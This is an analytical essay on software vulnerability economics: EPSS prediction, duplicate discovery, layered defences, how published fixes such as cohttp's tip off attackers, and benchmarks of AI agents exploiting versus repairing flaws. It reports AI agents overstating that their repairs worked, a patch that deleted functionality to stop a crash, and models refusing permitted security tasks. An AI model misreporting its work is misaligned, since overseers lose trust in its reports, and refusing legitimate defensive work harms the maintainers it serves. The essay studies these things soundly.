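Random selection would have caught about two of the 40 flaws in the 2025 group. EPSS caught 16, about eight times as many, but missed the other 24. Its efficiency was below 1% in both periods. Part of the drop from 47% must come from the shortness of the government's list, since some of the selected flaws were probably exploited without appearing on it. CVSS did badly in 2025 partly because it gives so many of the worst flaws the same score. In that group, 3,743 flaws were tied at 9.8, and Martinuz and Ceravolo had to use publication date to choose which of them would fill 1,678 of the 1,919 places. The 2026 numbers are too small to show which score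 is better.

When the selection was widened to the top 10%, EPSS caught 20 of the 40 flaws from 2025, but still only 3 of the 11 from 2026. The operator with 1,000 flaws and 100 fixes would fix about seven of the 14 dangerous ones at the 2025 rate, or about four at the 2026 rate. Both results are much better than the 1.4 expected from choosing at random, but they leave at least half of the dangerous flaws unfixed.

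A defender who waits for a better score also risks being attacked in the meantime. Of the 132 flaws in the 2025 group that reached the government's list within 210 days of publication, 92 were there by day 30, so the test did not measure whether EPSS could predict them. Some attacks start before EPSS can score the flaw. Garrity found that 23% of the flaws newly listed in the first half of 2026 showed evidence of exploitation on or before the day their CVE was published. Because EPSS covers only published flaws, it can help operators but not a maintainer with 45 unpublished reports.

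*FORGE* (2026), a paper on testing exploits automatically, adds that EPSS counts the existence of exploit code as a strong signal but mostly doesn't check that the code works. This seems to be a weakness, since VulnCheck rejected about half of the public exploits it reviewed after React2Shell. The paper also cites research by Parla showing that severe flaws often have a low EPSS score, or none, when they enter the government's list.

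Empirical Security sells another model that adds live attack data. The company's *Empirical Foundation Model Benchmarks* reports that attackers later exploited nine out of ten flaws that the model scored in its top 2%, and that these made up 75% of all exploited flaws. Those are the vendor's own results, and some of the success must come from recognising attacks that have already begun. Recognising these attacks helps operators who haven't been hit yet, but not the first victims.

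### When both sides find the same flaw

A defender who finds an unpublished flaw would like to know whether an attacker has found it too, because fixing it takes an option away from the attacker only if they have found it or would have found it later.

Two studies from 2017 estimated how often people find the same flaw independently. Ablon and Bogart, at the research organisation RAND, got access to a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits and checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since made public. They estimated that other people make public about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection in a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock*, examined public records of more than 4,300 flaws in products such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and counted those that more than one person had reported. They estimated that someone else finds 15% to 20% of flaws within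 a year.

The two rates differ partly because of what each study could detect. RAND would have missed a second finder who also kept quiet. Herr and colleagues studied popular products that many people were searching at once, and finders who wanted to report what they found. Neither study directly measured how many of an attacker's flaws a defender's own search will find, which is what a defender wants to know.

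If an attacker has 20 exploits and the defender fixes every flaw they both know about, roughly 19 exploits still work when the overlap is 5.7%, and roughly 16 when it is 20%. On the older evidence, finding and fixing flaws one at a time did little against an attacker with a private stock of exploits.

If language models now find much the same bugs for everyone, as Valsorda claims, that would greatly change which flaws a defender needs to fix. There are some examples of this overlap. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) describes several entries with a patch dated before Anthropic reported the flaw, so the maintainer may already have known about it. Another team, AISLE, found and fixed a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library well before Anthropic reported the same one.

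The ledger as a whole gives weaker support. In September, VulnCheck counted 245 withdrawn findings among 2,736 entries, or 9%. By November there were 419 among 7,349, or 6%. Only some of the withdrawn findings were flaws that somebody else already knew about, so the recorded overlap is smaller than these percentages. The true overlap could be larger, because maintainers had not yet dealt with most of the reports and may not have said which they already knew about. The ledger also can't show what attackers have found and kept to themselves.

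Anthropic's duplicates of its own findings may be better evidence. By November they made up 1,654 of the 7,349 entries, or 23%. If a company keeps finding the same flaws when it searches the same code again with similar models, an attacker with a similar model should find many of them too. But some of these duplicates may come from a single search that reported one mistake at several places in the code, and those wouldn't show what other people find. Nobody seems to have tried having separate teams search the same software with different models and comparing their lists.

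Duplicates can also help to estimate how many flaws are left. Aggarwal and Singh, in *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*, a post from the bug-reporting company HackerOne, describe a method that biologists use to count frogs. If one search finds 41 flaws, another finds 62, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is

41 × 62 / 6 ≈ 424

The second search found six of the first search's 41 flaws, or about 15%, so the 62 flaws it found are probably about 15% of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 420. If 30 flaws had turned up in both searches, the estimated total would be only 85.

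This works only if the searches are independent. Two people running the same model might have 30 flaws in common because the model is good at finding those, and both miss hundreds of others that it can't find. The estimate of 85 would then be much too low. The defender would still be well placed against attackers who use the same model, since they would miss the same flaws, but not against someone who searches in a different way.

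Duplicate reports take time to read and lead to no new fixes, but counting them helps a maintainer set priorities. A flaw that five people found independently is more likely to be known to attackers than one that a single person found, which is a good reason to fix it first. A maintainer who deletes duplicates without counting them loses this information.

Overlap favours the defender, as Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated, but only if defenders fix the flaws that both sides have found. Suppose overlap has risen to 80% and defenders fix 12% of those flaws, which is the proportion of Anthropic's reports that had led to a patch by November. They would stop about 10% of the attacker's exploits (0.8 × 0.12), and 18 of the 20 would still work. A maintainer's list of unfixed reports would then also be a fairly good list of the flaws attackers have found.

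### Getting through several layers

An attacker with a working exploit for an unfixed flaw may still not get what they came for. Gaynor made this the centre of his 2018 case against the saying that attackers need just one vulnerability. He lists several measures that remove no flaws at all, and so look worthless to anyone who thinks the defender's job is to close every one:

- Sandboxing runs risky code, such as an image decoder, in a restricted space. An attacker who takes over the decoder can reach little from there without another flaw.
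- Exploit mitigations are protections built into a program or system that make flaws harder to use, or impossible.
- Storing passwords only in scrambled form makes them worth less to whoever steals them.
- Monitoring catches some intruders before they finish.

If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each of three layers, and we assume for now that the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With a 50% chance in each layer it is 12.5%, and with a 90% chance it is 73%.

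Monitoring lowers these odds further. If every step also carries a 20% chance of an alarm that ends the attack, the 73% falls to 37%, because the attacker now has to succeed and stay unnoticed at all three steps. Gaynor's claim that monitoring forces the attacker to be perfect is exaggerated on these numbers, but monitoring does leave the attacker less room for error.

Aggarwal and Singh reply that layers protect only when flaws are scarce. When a usable flaw is likely at every step, a long chain is not much harder than a short one, and they write that dense environments "turn depth into exposure." Their arithmetic is right, since 73% is not far below 90%. They are less convincing on whether flaws are that common. Their estimate of 8,000 flaws in a codebase comes from invented search results. Their best real example is a two-week search of Firefox in early 2026, in which Claude found 22 vulnerabilities,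 14 of them high in severity, after decades of review by other people. The search shows that careful people had missed a good deal, but not how likely a usable flaw is in each of Firefox's layers. They also point out that a newer model could exploit far more of the same Firefox bugs than an older one, but this measures the models' skill and not the number of bugs.

Defenders can also use AI to search each layer for flaws. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, argues that a defender can stop an exploit chain by breaking any one link, because the attacker needs all of them. It adds that defenders used to lack the time to inspect every layer. Now they can run an AI agent on the sandbox one week and on another boundary the next.

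How much this helps depends on where the repairs go. Suppose each of the three layers has ten usable flaws, and the attacker has a 20.6% chance of having an exploit for any particular one. The attacker then has about a 90% chance of getting through each layer and a 73% chance of getting through all three. Nine repairs spread evenly, three to a layer, lower the chance of getting through all three to 51%. Nine in the same layer lower it to 17%, and a tenth would close that layer.

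With layers, the "all" in premise 1 refers to the flaws in a single layer, because an attacker needs a usable flaw in every layer and a defender can stop the attack by closing all the flaws in one. That is still hard, but it is much less work than closing every flaw in the system, and it makes sense to choose a layer with little code. PentesterLab's "one link" understates the difficulty. Fixing one bug breaks a particular chain, but an attacker who has another exploit for the same layer can replace the link.

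PentesterLab also thinks defenders have better tools. It argues that teams that sell exploits work in secrecy and can't send their targets' code to an outside AI service, so they have to use models they can run themselves, which are months behind. That may well be true of exploit sellers, but the criminals in Anthropic's September report used Claude.

The assumption that the layers are independent matters more than any of these numbers. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each of three layers, a single flaw that lets them skip the other two raises the overall chance from 0.1% to 10%. A flaw in the operating system's kernel can let an attacker skip layers when the kernel enforces the sandbox, and a stolen administrator's password can do the same without any flaw. Gaynor warns that developers tend to overestimate how much trouble their mitigations cause attackers, and recommends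 having skilled people attack the system instead of guessing.

He also admits that the economic argument fails for a defender who has misjudged the enemy. A company that takes too much effort for amateurs to attack may still take little effort for the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015), in *The Defender's Dilemma*, also accept that most hackers weigh effort against gain and will leave a hard target alone. But they think an organisation facing a state intelligence service determined to get in needs a nearly impenetrable system, and that premise 1 is only a slight exaggeration for that organisation.

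## How a published fix confirms a flaw for attackers

Fixing a flaw protects the systems that install the fix and can make the others easier to attack. Anyone who reads a change to open-source code can learn that a flaw is real and where it is, and the advisory often includes its severity. For closed products, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. In the image-decoder example, the fix is a check on the product of width and height. An attacker who sees the new check knows which part of the library to study without fuzzing it first.

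By the time a fix is published, the maintainer has done much of the attacker's validation. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 candidates were real flaws and 20 were exploitable. An attacker who spent five hours on each candidate needed about 240 hours to reach the first exploitable one. If the maintainer publishes fixes for all 100 real flaws and the attacker studies only those, the attacker reaches the first exploitable one after about five attempts, or 24 hours. Severity ratings would shorten the search further.

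Reading patches for clues about the flaws they fix is an old practice, but it used to take an expert hours. PentesterLab argued in July 2026 that publishing a patch once gave defenders some time, because an attacker had to spot the relevant change, work out the original mistake and build an exploit. With AI, trying this takes almost no effort. Attackers still have to find unpatched systems.

### The cohttp case

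Cohttp is a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml. In August 2026 its maintainers fixed a flaw that let outsiders request files outside the folder a server was supposed to share. Madhavapeddy (2026), a Cambridge computer scientist who worked on the fix, writes in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* that the person who reported the flaw had found it with Claude Fable.

The first three dates below come from OCaml's official advisory, *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026). The CVE date comes from *CVE-2026-82481* (2026) in OSV, a public database of open-source flaws, and the last entry comes from *CVE-2026-82481*, a status page of the Linux distribution Debian.

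| August 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | OCaml's security team receives the report |
| 14 | The proposed fix becomes public, for other developers to review |
| 20 | Cohttp 6.3.0 comes out with the fix |
| 29 | The flaw gets a CVE entry, with a severity of 8.7 out of 10 |
| 29 or later | Debian still lists cohttp as vulnerable in every release shown |

About ten minutes after the fix became public, Madhavapeddy's own website started receiving requests that matched the flaw, according to his logs. He infers that automated watchers follow public code repositories and had reacted to the fix. This is plausible, but scanners have tried this common type of attack on web servers for decades, so some of the requests might have arrived anyway. His timeline doesn't compare them with requests from earlier days. The requests were only probes, and he reports no break-in.

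Before the fix was public, he had also asked AI agents to check the affected code for a general type of mistake, without first studying the proposed patch in detail. Claude Fable refused on security grounds. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, found several related problems, and his agent built an exploit that worked against a test server in under a minute. He concludes that a rumour of a bug is now enough for an attacker.

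He told the agent which library to search and what kind of mistake to look for, which is more specific than a rumour. He describes no run without the hint for comparison, and instead cites an experiment by Fang and colleagues in which a GPT-4 agent exploited 13 of 15 known flaws (87%) with their public descriptions and one (7%) without them. GPT-4 is now a very old model. Newer models find far more flaws without help, so a hint may make less difference now, but in that case keeping it secret would also protect less.

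Whoever sent the probes, attackers could study the fix for six days before operators had a release to install. The late CVE entry made this worse for operators whose tools look for known flaws by CVE number, because those tools had nothing to match until 29 August, while attackers could find the flaw by watching the code. Willison (2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, as saying that CVE numbers used to take two or three days and now take three to four weeks, so he has to publish his fixes with the number marked as pending.

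Some operators must change their own code as well as install cohttp 6.3.0. According to the release announcement, *Cohttp 6.3.0 released (OSEC-2026-16)*, servers that use a page's path to decide who may see it must also call a new function, which the library does not apply by default because existing programs may depend on the old behaviour. Attackers can learn from the announcement what to look for in the code of operators who haven't made this change.

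### Missing backports and public crash lists

A fix can be public for much longer than six days without reaching users. Many projects write new code in a main branch and maintain released versions separately, so developers have to copy each security fix into every version that people still use, which is called backporting. Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, interviews Nisimi, an Orca Security researcher who searches for fixes that developers made in the main branch but never copied to the latest release. Nisimi says his scans have found thousands. Some may be false positives, for example because the released version never had the faulty code.

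According to Nisimi, most of these maintainers knew they were fixing a vulnerability. Their change notes often cite a security advisory number, which is how he found the most serious cases. Backporting is mostly manual because only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small projects tend to neglect it. Some have a label for changes that need backporting but forget to use it. An operator who has installed the latest release may think the flaw is gone, while an attacker can read the fix and see that the release lacks it.

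Public lists of unfixed crashes reveal less about each flaw than a published fix does. Syzbot publicly posts the crashes it finds in the Linux kernel, often with a program that reproduces them. Usually nobody has worked out whether a crash is exploitable, so an attacker still has to do that, though a tool like SyzScope could help pick out the dangerous ones. But operators have no fix to install yet, so publishing the list is hard to defend unless it attracts enough people to repair the bugs.

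### What a negative time to exploit means

Time to exploit is the usual measure of how quickly attackers act. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, counts it from the release of a patch to the first observed attack (*The find-fix asymmetry*, 2026). The average was 63 days in 2018–19, 32 in 2021–22, five in 2023 and −1 in 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates −7 days for 2025.

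The average can be negative because it includes zero-days, which attackers used before there was a patch. Suppose attackers use six flaws 25 days before the patch and four flaws 20 days after it. The average is (6 × −25 + 4 × 20) / 10, or −7 days, although operators had 20 days to patch each of the four later flaws. So the figure does not mean that operators have no time to act on a typical patch. It is an even worse measure of how fast attackers learn from patches, because attackers who use a zero-day know about the flaw before the patch exists.

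The −7-day figure is weak evidence that automated exploit-writing has arrived, though Madhavapeddy cites it as a sign of this. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Two other cases that Madhavapeddy mentions fit his argument better. Attackers first tried to exploit a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, nine hours after the advisory, with no public proof of concept to copy. For Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, the first attempt came 20 hours after the advisory.

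The fall from 63 days probably overstates the change. FireEye Mandiant found that most exploitation in 2018 and 2019 happened before the patch or within a few days of it, so a minority of very late attacks must have pulled the average up to 63. The late attacks on flaws published in 2025 have not happened yet. The early data is also biased because almost nobody kept lists of exploited flaws in 2018, according to a critique of Zero Day Clock on the Jericho blog.

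The average also counts only the first attack on each flaw, so it leaves out any new attackers that a patch attracts to a zero-day. A patch attracted new attackers to a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint in 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that at least two groups exploited the flaw before the patch and three more did so afterwards.

Other trackers use different start and end points. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* includes VulnCheck's figures, and TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* includes figures from the security firm Flashpoint. Rapid7 published its own in its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*.

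| Source | From | To | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Patch | First observed attack | Mean −7 days | Mean −1 day |
| Infosecurity Magazine | CVE publication | First evidence of attack | Median 80 days | Median 120 days |
| TechRadar | Public disclosure | First observed attack | Mean 44 days | Mean 745 days |
| Rapid7 | Publication | Entry in the US government's list | Median 5 days, mean 28.5 | Median 8.5 days, mean 61 |

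If one of the cohttp probes had led to a break-in on 14 August, the time to exploit would be zero days measured from the public fix, −6 days from the release and −15 days from the CVE. VulnCheck would have counted the flaw among those exploited on or before publication, along with true zero-days. The 80-day median is long partly because VulnCheck includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to use.

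VulnCheck's numbers are consistent with published information having become more useful to attackers. The median age of flaws when exploited fell by a third between 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the share exploited on or before publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. Attackers therefore seem to have become faster after publication. But the number of new CVEs was also growing quickly, which would lower the average age of exploited flaws even if attackers worked no faster, because they had more young flaws to choose from.

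### How long operators take

Operators are generally slower than attackers, and Guo and colleagues list slow remediation as one of their asymmetries. VPNCentral's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* reports on 52 exploited flaws tracked by the security firm Qualys. Operators fixed 88% of them more slowly than attackers exploited them. For about half of the 52, attackers had an exploit before any patch existed, so operators could not have been first. Of the roughly 26 flaws that operators could have fixed first, they were too late for about 20.

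*The find-fix asymmetry* puts the time to fix serious flaws in web software at about 48 to 76 days, with little change over the years. Williams (2026), in *Orca Security flags AI secrets & supply chain gaps*, reports Orca Security data from 1,079 organisations, 77% of which keep high or critical flaws for more than 90 days in their containers, which are packages that hold software and everything it needs to run. The 77% is a share of organisations and not a typical delay, so it doesn't show that fixes usually take longer in containers. One forgotten container is presumably enough to put a company in that group.

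An operator who takes 60 days to install a fix is exposed for 30 days if attackers need 30 days to build an exploit, and for 59 days if they need one day. Cutting the attackers' time from one day to ten minutes adds less than a day of exposure. Once attackers can build an exploit within a day, the length of exposure depends almost entirely on how fast the operator installs the fix.

### Hiding the signal or shortening exposure

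Preparing the cohttp fix in private and publishing it with the release would have removed the attackers' six-day head start. That would have helped, because operators could do nothing in those six days. But attackers would have had the same information on release day, while Debian's users were still waiting for the fix. Working in private would also have meant losing the extra reviewers Madhavapeddy hoped to get by making the fix public. A maintainer can instead publish a fix without mentioning security, but this may mislead operators more than attackers. Attackers can have an AI model examine every change, while operators who update only for security fixes will postpone this one.

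Embargoes, which keep the details of a flaw secret for an agreed period, mainly keep attackers from confirming that the flaw exists. Project Zero (2019), Google's bug-hunting team, gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw and, if the fix arrives in time, waits another 30 days before publishing its report. The extra 30 days protect operators only until attackers work out the flaw from the fix, which they are increasingly likely to do. A shorter embargo before the fix can reduce exposure to anyone who has found the flaw independently, but only if it leads to an earlier fix. An overloaded maintainer may miss the earlier deadline, and attackers then learn about a flaw that has no patch.

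Continuous releases shorten exposure by letting operators install each fix right away. A project that supported only its newest version would also have no backports to forget. Willy (2026), writing on a security mailing list, thinks giving up stable versions would cause more problems than it solves, because developers would have to be extremely cautious with every change and would often put off necessary changes that break existing programs. More frequent releases also don't help operators who don't install them.

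Automatic updates shorten the installation delay, which is usually the longest. Google can push fixes directly to Chrome users, but Madhavapeddy points out that OCaml's developers do not control the machines where their software runs. Operators who cannot update quickly can use virtual patching, which a reader's comment on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026) lists among Madhavapeddy's proposals. This usually means filtering out requests that look like the attack before they reach the server. It reduces exposure until the real fix is installed, though attackers may find a variant that the filter misses.

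Installing every update immediately brings a different risk, because criminals sometimes slip malicious code into a new release of a legitimate project. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of organisations use outside libraries within a day of their release. LWN, a news site for Linux developers, describes a proposal to wait a while before installing new versions, in the expectation that security firms and others will catch the malicious ones first. Proponents claim this would cut exposure to such releases by 80–90%. But waiting a week also gives anyone who has read a genuine security fix another week to exploit the flaw it reveals.

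Operators could delay installing ordinary releases and install security fixes at once. To tell the two apart, they need someone other than the publisher to label security fixes promptly, since a criminal who controls a release can call it a security fix. A CVE entry could serve as the label, but the one for cohttp came nine days after the release.

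## AI systems measured at exploiting and repairing the same flaws

Labelling a security fix and installing it quickly help only if the fix works. AI models now write many fixes and can also write exploits, so researchers have tested them on both tasks. The models do much better at repair in some tests and much better at attack in others. Much of this difference comes from how testers define a successful defence, which can mean stopping one exploit or all of them.

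### Stopping one known exploit

*BountyBench* (2025) uses 40 flaws in 25 real systems, for which finders had received rewards of $10 to $30,485. The test subjects are agents, meaning AI models with tools for running commands and editing files. Each agent gets up to three attempts at finding a flaw, exploiting a known one and patching a known one. The best agent at finding flaws, OpenAI's Codex CLI with the model o3-high, found 12.5% of them, or five of the 40. Agents did much better when they knew about the flaw:

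| Agent | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 47.5% | 90% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 32.5% | 90% |
| Claude Code | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Seven custom agents | 17.5–67.5% | 25–60% |

The first three agents are commercial coding tools, and their file-editing features may help more with patches than with exploits. The two Codex agents also refused some tasks on safety grounds (14.1% with o3-high and 11.2% with o4-mini). Refusals can't explain the whole gap, because Claude Code never refused and still patched far more flaws than it exploited. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably score higher.

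*BountyBench* accepted a patch if it stopped the testers' exploit and the system still passed a set of checks. It acknowledges that some accepted patches may not fully remove the flaw.

Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested newer models on 209 publicly known memory-safety flaws, mistakes like the image decoder's that make a program read or write the wrong memory. The attacking and repairing agents received the same crash diagnostics. An attack succeeded if its input reproduced the visible evidence of the flaw, such as a crash. A repair succeeded if the patched program built and no longer showed that evidence.

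| System | Attack successes | Repair successes | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode with GPT-5.5 | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) | −11.0 points |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) | −22.5 points |
| OpenCode with GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) | +6.7 points |

The last difference is inconclusive. The 209 flaws come from only 46 code repositories, and when Heldt and colleagues account for this, the 95% interval runs from 1.8 points in favour of attack to 15.1 points in favour of repair. For the other two systems, the whole interval favours attack.

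GPT-5.3-Codex made more repairs than successful attacks, but only because it is worse at attacking than GPT-5.5. It made 40 fewer successful attacks than GPT-5.5 and three fewer repairs. The gap between attack and repair can also be much larger for some kinds of flaws than for others. Opus 4.7 reproduced all 20 of the use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, but repaired only 11.

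The test was easy for defenders, at least as easy as in *BountyBench*, yet two of the three systems did better at attacking. This is probably because the test was even easier for attackers, who needed only a proof of concept. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could take the next step on 898 real flaws, turning a supplied input that triggers the flaw into a working exploit. The best models succeeded on a fair number, but the task remained difficult. GPT-5.5's 201 proofs of concept would therefore probably yield far fewer working exploits.

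### Stopping every input that triggers the flaw

Suppose an agent receives the image decoder's crash report, which points to the loop that copies pixels. A size check inside that loop would stop the fuzzer's file from crashing the library. But the library would still reserve too little memory because of the faulty multiplication, and other code that writes to that memory could overflow it.

In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built 213 repair tasks from flaws whose cause is outside the functions listed in the crash report. For each flaw, they used fuzzers to find other inputs that trigger it, typically a few dozen. They also collected harmless inputs and compared the patched program's output on these with that of a version they had repaired by hand.

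| What the patch must do | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Average of 11 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the original crashing input | 97.2% | 83.1% |
| Stop all the crashing inputs | 81.7% | 65.9% |
| Also keep the program working correctly | 59.2% | 45.3% |

Codex's patches stopped the original input from causing a crash in 207 tasks, but 81 of those patches failed a later check. In 41 of the 81, the agent had added a check near the crash, as in the decoder example. Other patches stopped the crash by changing what the program does. An agent called Buttercup avoided an overflow in nDPI, a library for analysing network traffic, by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections.

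Shen and colleagues read the Codex patches that had passed every test, including the strictest, and found that 7.1% still left part of the flaw's cause in place. Excluding those patches would lower the 59% to about 55%. But the researchers chose flaws whose cause is hard to locate, so agents would probably do better on a typical set.

Shen and colleagues did not measure attacks. If attackers could exploit 80% of the same flaws, then with the same patches and exploits, Codex's repair rate would be 17 points higher than the exploit rate under the easiest test and 21 points lower under the strictest.

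### Five environments without public answers

Models may have seen the published fixes for well-known flaws during training, so Heldt and colleagues also built five software environments around flaws with no public fix or advisory. Four involve flaws they had investigated themselves, and the fifth is a variant of a protocol that they constructed. Seven AI systems tried both to exploit and to repair the flaws, and received scores from 0 to 1, with partial credit. A repair also had to preserve the software's normal functions.

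The last column of this table comes from a separate experiment, in which attackers and defenders took turns:

| Environment | Average attack score | Average repair score | Rounds attackers won after a code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.50 | 47 of 49 |
| B | 0.32 | 0.38 | 21 of 21 |
| C | 0.19 | 0 | 11 of 11 |
| D0 | 0.33 | 0 | 14 of 14 |
| D1 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 22 of 22 |

Attack scored higher in three of five environments and repair in two, with average scores of 0.36 for attack and 0.19 for repair. But the two roles had different success criteria, so equal scores do not necessarily represent equal achievements. Heldt and colleagues also chose software they knew well, and five environments are too few to represent software in general. In two further environments with cryptographic flaws, repair led by 0.60 and 0.20.

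Trouble finding the faulty code was only one reason defenders failed. Hints about its location raised average repair scores by 0.11 in environments A and B and by 0.19 in D1, but made no difference in C or D0. In one pair of runs in environment B, both agents stopped the first exploit. The agent with the hint also stopped the other attacks in the test and kept the software working, so it scored 1, while the agent without the hint scored 0.

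### When attackers can try again

In the turn-taking experiment, the defending agent changed the software, then the attacking agent read the patch and tried to get past it. Defenders could also see the attackers' exploits. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had submitted a code change.

A typical defender would probably do much better than this. The attacker won a round if it exploited the software, or if the repair failed to build or broke a function. In environments C and D0, where none of the seven systems had earned any credit for repair, attackers may have won all 25 rounds without needing a new exploit. The rounds were also not independent. Each continued an existing session with the same agents and software, so a defender that misunderstood a flaw could lose repeatedly for the same reason. Heldt and colleagues examined the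 state of the patch in detail for only five rounds, so the number of wins in which the attacker got past a working patch is unknown. In at least one, a test confirmed that the original exploit had stopped working, the attacker read the patch, and a later attack succeeded.

Letting attackers read the patch is fairly realistic for open-source software, as the cohttp case showed, but less so for a hosted service, because attackers can't see its code.

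A second measurement leaves out broken repairs. Heldt and colleagues looked at 524 intervals in which the first exploit had stopped working and the software did not change between tests. In 92 of them, or 18%, at least one other exploit still worked. Some intervals cover unfinished work, so the rate for finished repairs could be lower. But the testers tried only a limited number of exploits, and an untested one may have worked in some of the other 432 intervals. Many intervals also come from the same runs, so they are no more independent than the rounds.

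### Defending a running machine

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, had AI agents attack and defend at the same time. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, both running Claude Sonnet 4. This gave 46 results for each role:

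| Result | Teams | Share of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Patched a flaw, kept all services running and kept the attacker out | 7 | 15.2% |

If a single patch counts as success, defence leads by 26 points, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.019). Fewer than half of the teams that patched something also kept their services fully available. Defending agents often lost uptime by changing settings that had nothing wrong with them, such as those for remote login. When defenders must also keep the attacker out, attack leads by 13 points.

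Neither of the stricter comparisons is statistically significant, and Balassone and colleagues describe the two sides as nearly equal. With only 46 teams, the data are also consistent with a large advantage for attackers. Under the strictest definition, the 95% interval runs from 3.6 points in favour of defence to 29.7 in favour of attack.

In the published match results, attackers broke into the machines of eight of the 25 teams that patched at least one flaw (32%) and five of the 21 teams that patched nothing (24%). This doesn't mean that patching was harmful, since some intrusions may have come before the patch, and a machine with an obvious flaw is easier both to patch and to attack. But patching at least one flaw is a poor measure of whether a machine is protected.

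A broader definition counts every machine that nobody broke into as a defensive success, which gives defenders 33 out of 46, or 72%. In many of those cases, the attacker failed regardless of what the defender did. The defensive success rate for the same matches therefore ranges from 15% to 72%, depending on the definition.

The contest also helped the defenders by giving them full administrator access to their own machine, while attackers started with only a network address. People sometimes had to redirect agents on either side. Alias Robotics, where Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches work, makes the tool that ran the agents. Balassone and colleagues offer their results as a counterexample to the claim that AI inherently favours attackers. They concede that a 15-minute match does not reproduce slow patching, which Guo and colleagues list among the defenders' main burdens.

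### Knowing which repair worked

An attacker can make several attempts and keep the exploit that works, whereas a defender who asks for several patches still has to work out which one is right. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) argue in *CWE-bench* that when AI systems are tested, a working exploit is proof in itself, but a patch that blocks the exploit is not proof that the flaw is fixed.

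In each of the 250 tasks, an agent gets a real code repository to which the researchers have added vulnerabilities. The agent also gets a description of the system and what to protect it against, but isn't told the type of flaw, where it is or how many places it occurs in. A patch passes if it blocks the researchers' exploits and the software still passes its functional tests. The best agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, succeeded in 67% of its attempts. Given four attempts per task, it produced at least one passing patch for 79% of the tasks.

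For 66 of the 250 tasks, some of this agent's four attempts passed and others failed. The researchers could identify the good patches because they had written the exploits and tests. A maintainer facing an unknown flaw doesn't have those and, without another good way to choose between the four patches, would do no better on average than the 67% success rate of a single attempt. *BountyBench* also allows more than one attempt, so its 90% success rate for patching may be too high for the same reason.

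Agents' own reports are an unreliable guide to which repairs work. Heldt and colleagues sampled 65 of 1,353 execution records and compared the agents' claims with their scores. In the nonpublic environments, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 sampled records with known scores, but nine of those repairs earned less than full credit. In the cryptographic tasks, one in five such claims was for a repair that earned less than full credit. More specific claims were not much more reliable. In ten nonpublic records, agents said that both the security and the functionality checks had passed, but seven of those repairs earned less than full credit.

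With only twelve records, the true share of overstated claims could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 91%, assuming the records are independent. A repair that earned less than full credit may still be partly right. Heldt and colleagues say only that the agents overstated their success, which does not show that they meant to deceive. In one run, an agent reported that its local tests had passed. Its patch removed the security failures but broke a working function and scored 0.

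Giving the agent a structured procedure for reviewing its work, instead of general instructions to review it, helped little. In eight of nine matched pairs of repair runs with GPT-6 Sol, both agents got the same score, which was 0 in six pairs. In the ninth pair, the agent with the structured procedure scored 0.83 and the other scored 0.

Attackers also face false claims, but they can often test them quickly. A maintainer who runs the original exploit against a patched program will see the exploit fail whether or not the repair is complete.

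### Missing work on both sides

Most of these tests begin with a real flaw. When agents have to find one, the scoring usually ignores false alarms. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) studied tests of AI on smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain). They point out that such benchmarks, including their own, measure only the share of real flaws that an agent finds. An agent that reports one real flaw and 1,000 imaginary ones gets the same score as one that reports only the real flaw.

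So these tests leave out most of the triage that occupies maintainers. Before the agent starts, the testers have settled whether a report is new and whether a bug is a vulnerability, which was the main disagreement over the 45 reports that Anthropic sent to curl.

The scores may therefore make discovery look like the harder part of defence. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, reports that five agents found 45–92% of 51 flaws and fixed 70–94% of those they found. Each attempt at finding a flaw cost $1.09 to $10.91 in model fees, compared with $0.12 to $1.19 for fixing one. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on 920 flaws, also found that they were good at writing patches but struggled to discover flaws and prove they existed.

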